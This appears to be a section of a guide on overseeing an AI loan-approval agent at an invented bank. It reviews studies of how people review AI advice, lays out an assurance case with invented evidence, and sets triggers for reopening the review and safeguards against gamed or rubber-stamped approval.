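Professionals who oversee an AI can still be swayed by its biased advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 banking and personnel staff in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Some received advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, but participants were equally likely to follow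 either. They often rejected even strong recommendations, yet the advice still biased their choices. Staff without an AI slightly favoured women, while those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Results from real lending are more encouraging. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 loans from a Chinese lender to small businesses. An AI model recommended the terms, and a loan officer made the final decision after an online meeting of about 30 minutes. The loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if the officers had followed the AI. But the officers' changes reduced the value of about 43% of the loans. The officers added less value at peak hours, around public holidays and when they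 had approved fewer loans than their colleagues.

The estimate of what the AI would have earned depends on several assumptions, such as that the same borrowers would default under different terms. It also measures profit, and very few borrowers in the sample failed to repay their principal. The study is therefore better evidence of when officers' judgement is useful than of how many bad loans they stop.

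*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications better together than either did alone. In Arizona State University's interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the gains came from a few cases in which people corrected the algorithm's mistakes. People who disagreed too often made the decisions worse.

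*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares a judge's bail decisions with and without recommendations from a risk score. The recommendations did not significantly improve the decisions, and the judge did not necessarily override the ones that should have been overridden.

A better agent can also make its reviewers less careful. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 CVs, and argues that people have less reason to pay attention as AI improves. According to the summary in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones with the higher-quality AI. The invented bank should therefore retest its underwriters as well as the agent when it moves to a better model.

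### What makes the review work better

Explanations helped Wang and colleagues' evaluators but harmed detection in the FCA experiment, perhaps because people used them for different purposes. According to Lu, seeing the algorithm's reasons helped evaluators notice when those reasons contradicted each other. Lu and Zhang (2025) report in *1 + 1 > 2?* that evaluators at a microloan company improved most when they had both the machine's explanations and a lot of information about the applicant. Two of the researchers worked on both studies, so the results are not fully independent.

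For the loan agent, this favours showing the underwriter conflicting facts, such as a $5,000 payslip beside an average of $3,600, rather than a paragraph on why the agent recommends approval. A forecast that the applicant will repay could also do harm. In the early results of *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people could tell right recommendations from wrong ones, but tended to do so less well when they also saw a predicted outcome.

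The underwriter's working conditions matter as much as what her screen shows. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training people on cases that are known to be wrong and ensuring that overriding the system does not hurt their careers when they have throughput targets. If the bank counts only how many referrals an underwriter closes, it rewards her for agreeing with the agent. Adding loan quality to the targets helps only partly. When the Chinese lender did so, personal connections and approval targets did less damage, but fatigue did more.

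Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The bank can provide both, for example by telling underwriters to recalculate income whenever the income figures in two documents differ by more than 10%, and by sending them the repayment records of the loans they approved.

Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, argues that organisations should test whether human oversight prevents harm and should not rely on it if it doesn't. The bank can run this test with the planted applications described earlier. Suppose the underwriters catch 34 of 40 over two months. That is 85%, but with so few cases the true rate could be between about 70% and 94%. If they caught only 20, the bank could have them decide applications with irregular incomes from the documents, without a recommendation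 from the agent.

### The assurance case

The bank can set out its reasons for launching in an assurance case, which gives, for each claim, the supporting argument, the evidence, and the remaining doubts.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The number and time limit make the claim falsifiable. The case also lists "defeaters", facts that would undo a claim. It argues only that someone could make the case for deployment once the planned controls exist and the evidence meets its targets, not that the agent is safe to deploy yet.

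RobotCorp's claim also covers any updates to the agent during the three months. The invented bank should exclude updates from its claim, because its test results come from one version of the model.

A short case for the loan agent might start with the claim that, over three months of deciding 100 applications a month for up to $3,000 each, the agent will cause no more harm than the board has accepted. The narrower claims below support this claim. All the results are invented.

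| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubts left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot lend without a confirmed identity | The lending system enforces this whatever the model does | Engineers sent 200 forbidden approvals, and the system rejected all of them | An impostor may pass the identity check |
| Every refusal notice gives the true reason | The agent cannot write notices | A lawyer compared 50 notices with the case files and found no differences | The verified figures may be wrong |
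| The agent misjudges income in fewer than 1 in 1,000 applications | It handled a wide range of test cases correctly | 300 varied runs without a failure | **The evidence does not support this claim** |
| Staff can stop the agent within an hour | A named person is always on duty | Two drills, which took 12 and 18 minutes | Both drills were on weekday mornings |

The 300 clean runs show only that the agent probably misjudges income in fewer than 1 in 100 applications. The bank would need about 3,000 clean runs to support the original claim. It could run them, or weaken the claim to 1 in 100 and consider what kind of launch that would justify.

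During the limited release, the agent will decide 300 applications, so an error rate of 1% would mean about three bad loans of at most $3,000 each. The board might well accept that total of up to about $9,000. At full volume, the same rate would mean up to 20 bad loans a month of up to $10,000 each, or up to $200,000 a month. The evidence therefore justifies the limited release but not the full launch.

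A safety case is harder to defeat when it uses several kinds of evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes between test results, comparisons with benchmarks, and explanations of how a model produces its behaviour. The bank has almost no evidence of the last kind for a rented model, which is another reason to rest its most important claims on hard limits.

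### When to reopen the review

The approval covers one version of the agent, doing one job, within set limits. The bank should reopen the review after any of these events:

- **A new model version.** The team reruns the full set of tests and measures the underwriters' catch rate again.
- **A new tool or permission.** The team adds it to the control structure and the FMEA.
- **A changed procedure or prompt.** The analyst repeats the encoding check for the affected rules, and the owner signs again.
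- **A higher limit.** The team recalculates the harm that each claim allows, as with the $9,000 and the $200,000.
- **An incident or a near miss.** The team looks for the cause and for other places where it could occur.

Near misses are easy to ignore because nobody loses anything. A forbidden approval that the lending system rejected is a near miss, just as it counted as a failure in the tests.

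People forget to report changes, so software should enforce part of this. The bank can record the approved versions of the prompt, tools and model, and have the lending system reject decisions from any other combination. The case should also expire after three months even if nothing seems to have changed.

The bank also needs measurements that would show a listed failure happening. The invented thresholds below are for full volume.

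| Failure | Measurement | Result that reopens the review |
|---|---|---|
| A loan to an impostor | Customers who report a loan they did not take out | One confirmed case |
| A false reason for a refusal | 50 notices a month, compared with the case files | One false reason |
| A debt missing from the credit report | New reports on 200 customers, a month after approval | Six customers who were over the 40% limit at approval |
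| Underwriters who stop checking | Share of planted faults they catch | Below 70% |
| Slow referrals | Age of the oldest undecided referral | 20 days |

The threshold of six comes from the risk the head of personal lending accepted. If 1% of approved customers were over the limit, a sample of 200 should contain about two of them, and would contain six or more only about 2% of the time. If the true rate had risen to 4%, the sample would contain six or more about 80% of the time.

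### How approval goes wrong

A bank can do all this work and still approve an agent that it should have stopped, for example if it lists the possible failures only after deciding to launch. Suppose the bank has told investors that the agent will launch on 1 March, and the team starts its failure list on 10 February. Team members know that a serious failure without a quick remedy would be unwelcome, so they are likely to describe it as minor or leave it out. The dates on the documents can reveal this. A list is more credible if the team started it before the engineers built the tools and it led to at least one design change than if every action on it closed in the same week.

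The project team may also score its own risks. Its members know the agent best, but they want it to launch. Under the bank's invented priority rules, the false refusal notice is a high priority, with scores of 7 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 8 for detection. Lowering occurrence to 3 and detection to 6 makes it a medium priority, and neither change looks dishonest. The team should propose the scores, but for the most severe failures, someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch should set them. Adding signatures from the same project would not help much, as the three approvers of the Revlon payment showed.

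The reviewer may also have no power to stop the launch. The validator might report that the income claim lacks evidence, and the agent might still go live with her objection listed as a "follow-up item". Effective challenge, as SR 26-2 describes it, requires that she can get things changed. To check this, an examiner could ask which launches she has delayed or stopped, and what happened to her afterwards. If she has never delayed or stopped one, the projects may all have been good, but the examiner should read a few of her old reports to check.

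The bank can give her that power in software by withholding the agent's credentials for the live lending system until she signs. If she approves the limited release on condition that the team completes 3,000 test runs, the credentials can cover 100 applications a month and expire after three months. The team then has to bring her the results before the agent can continue. Senior managers who want to overrule her have to do so in writing, under their own names.
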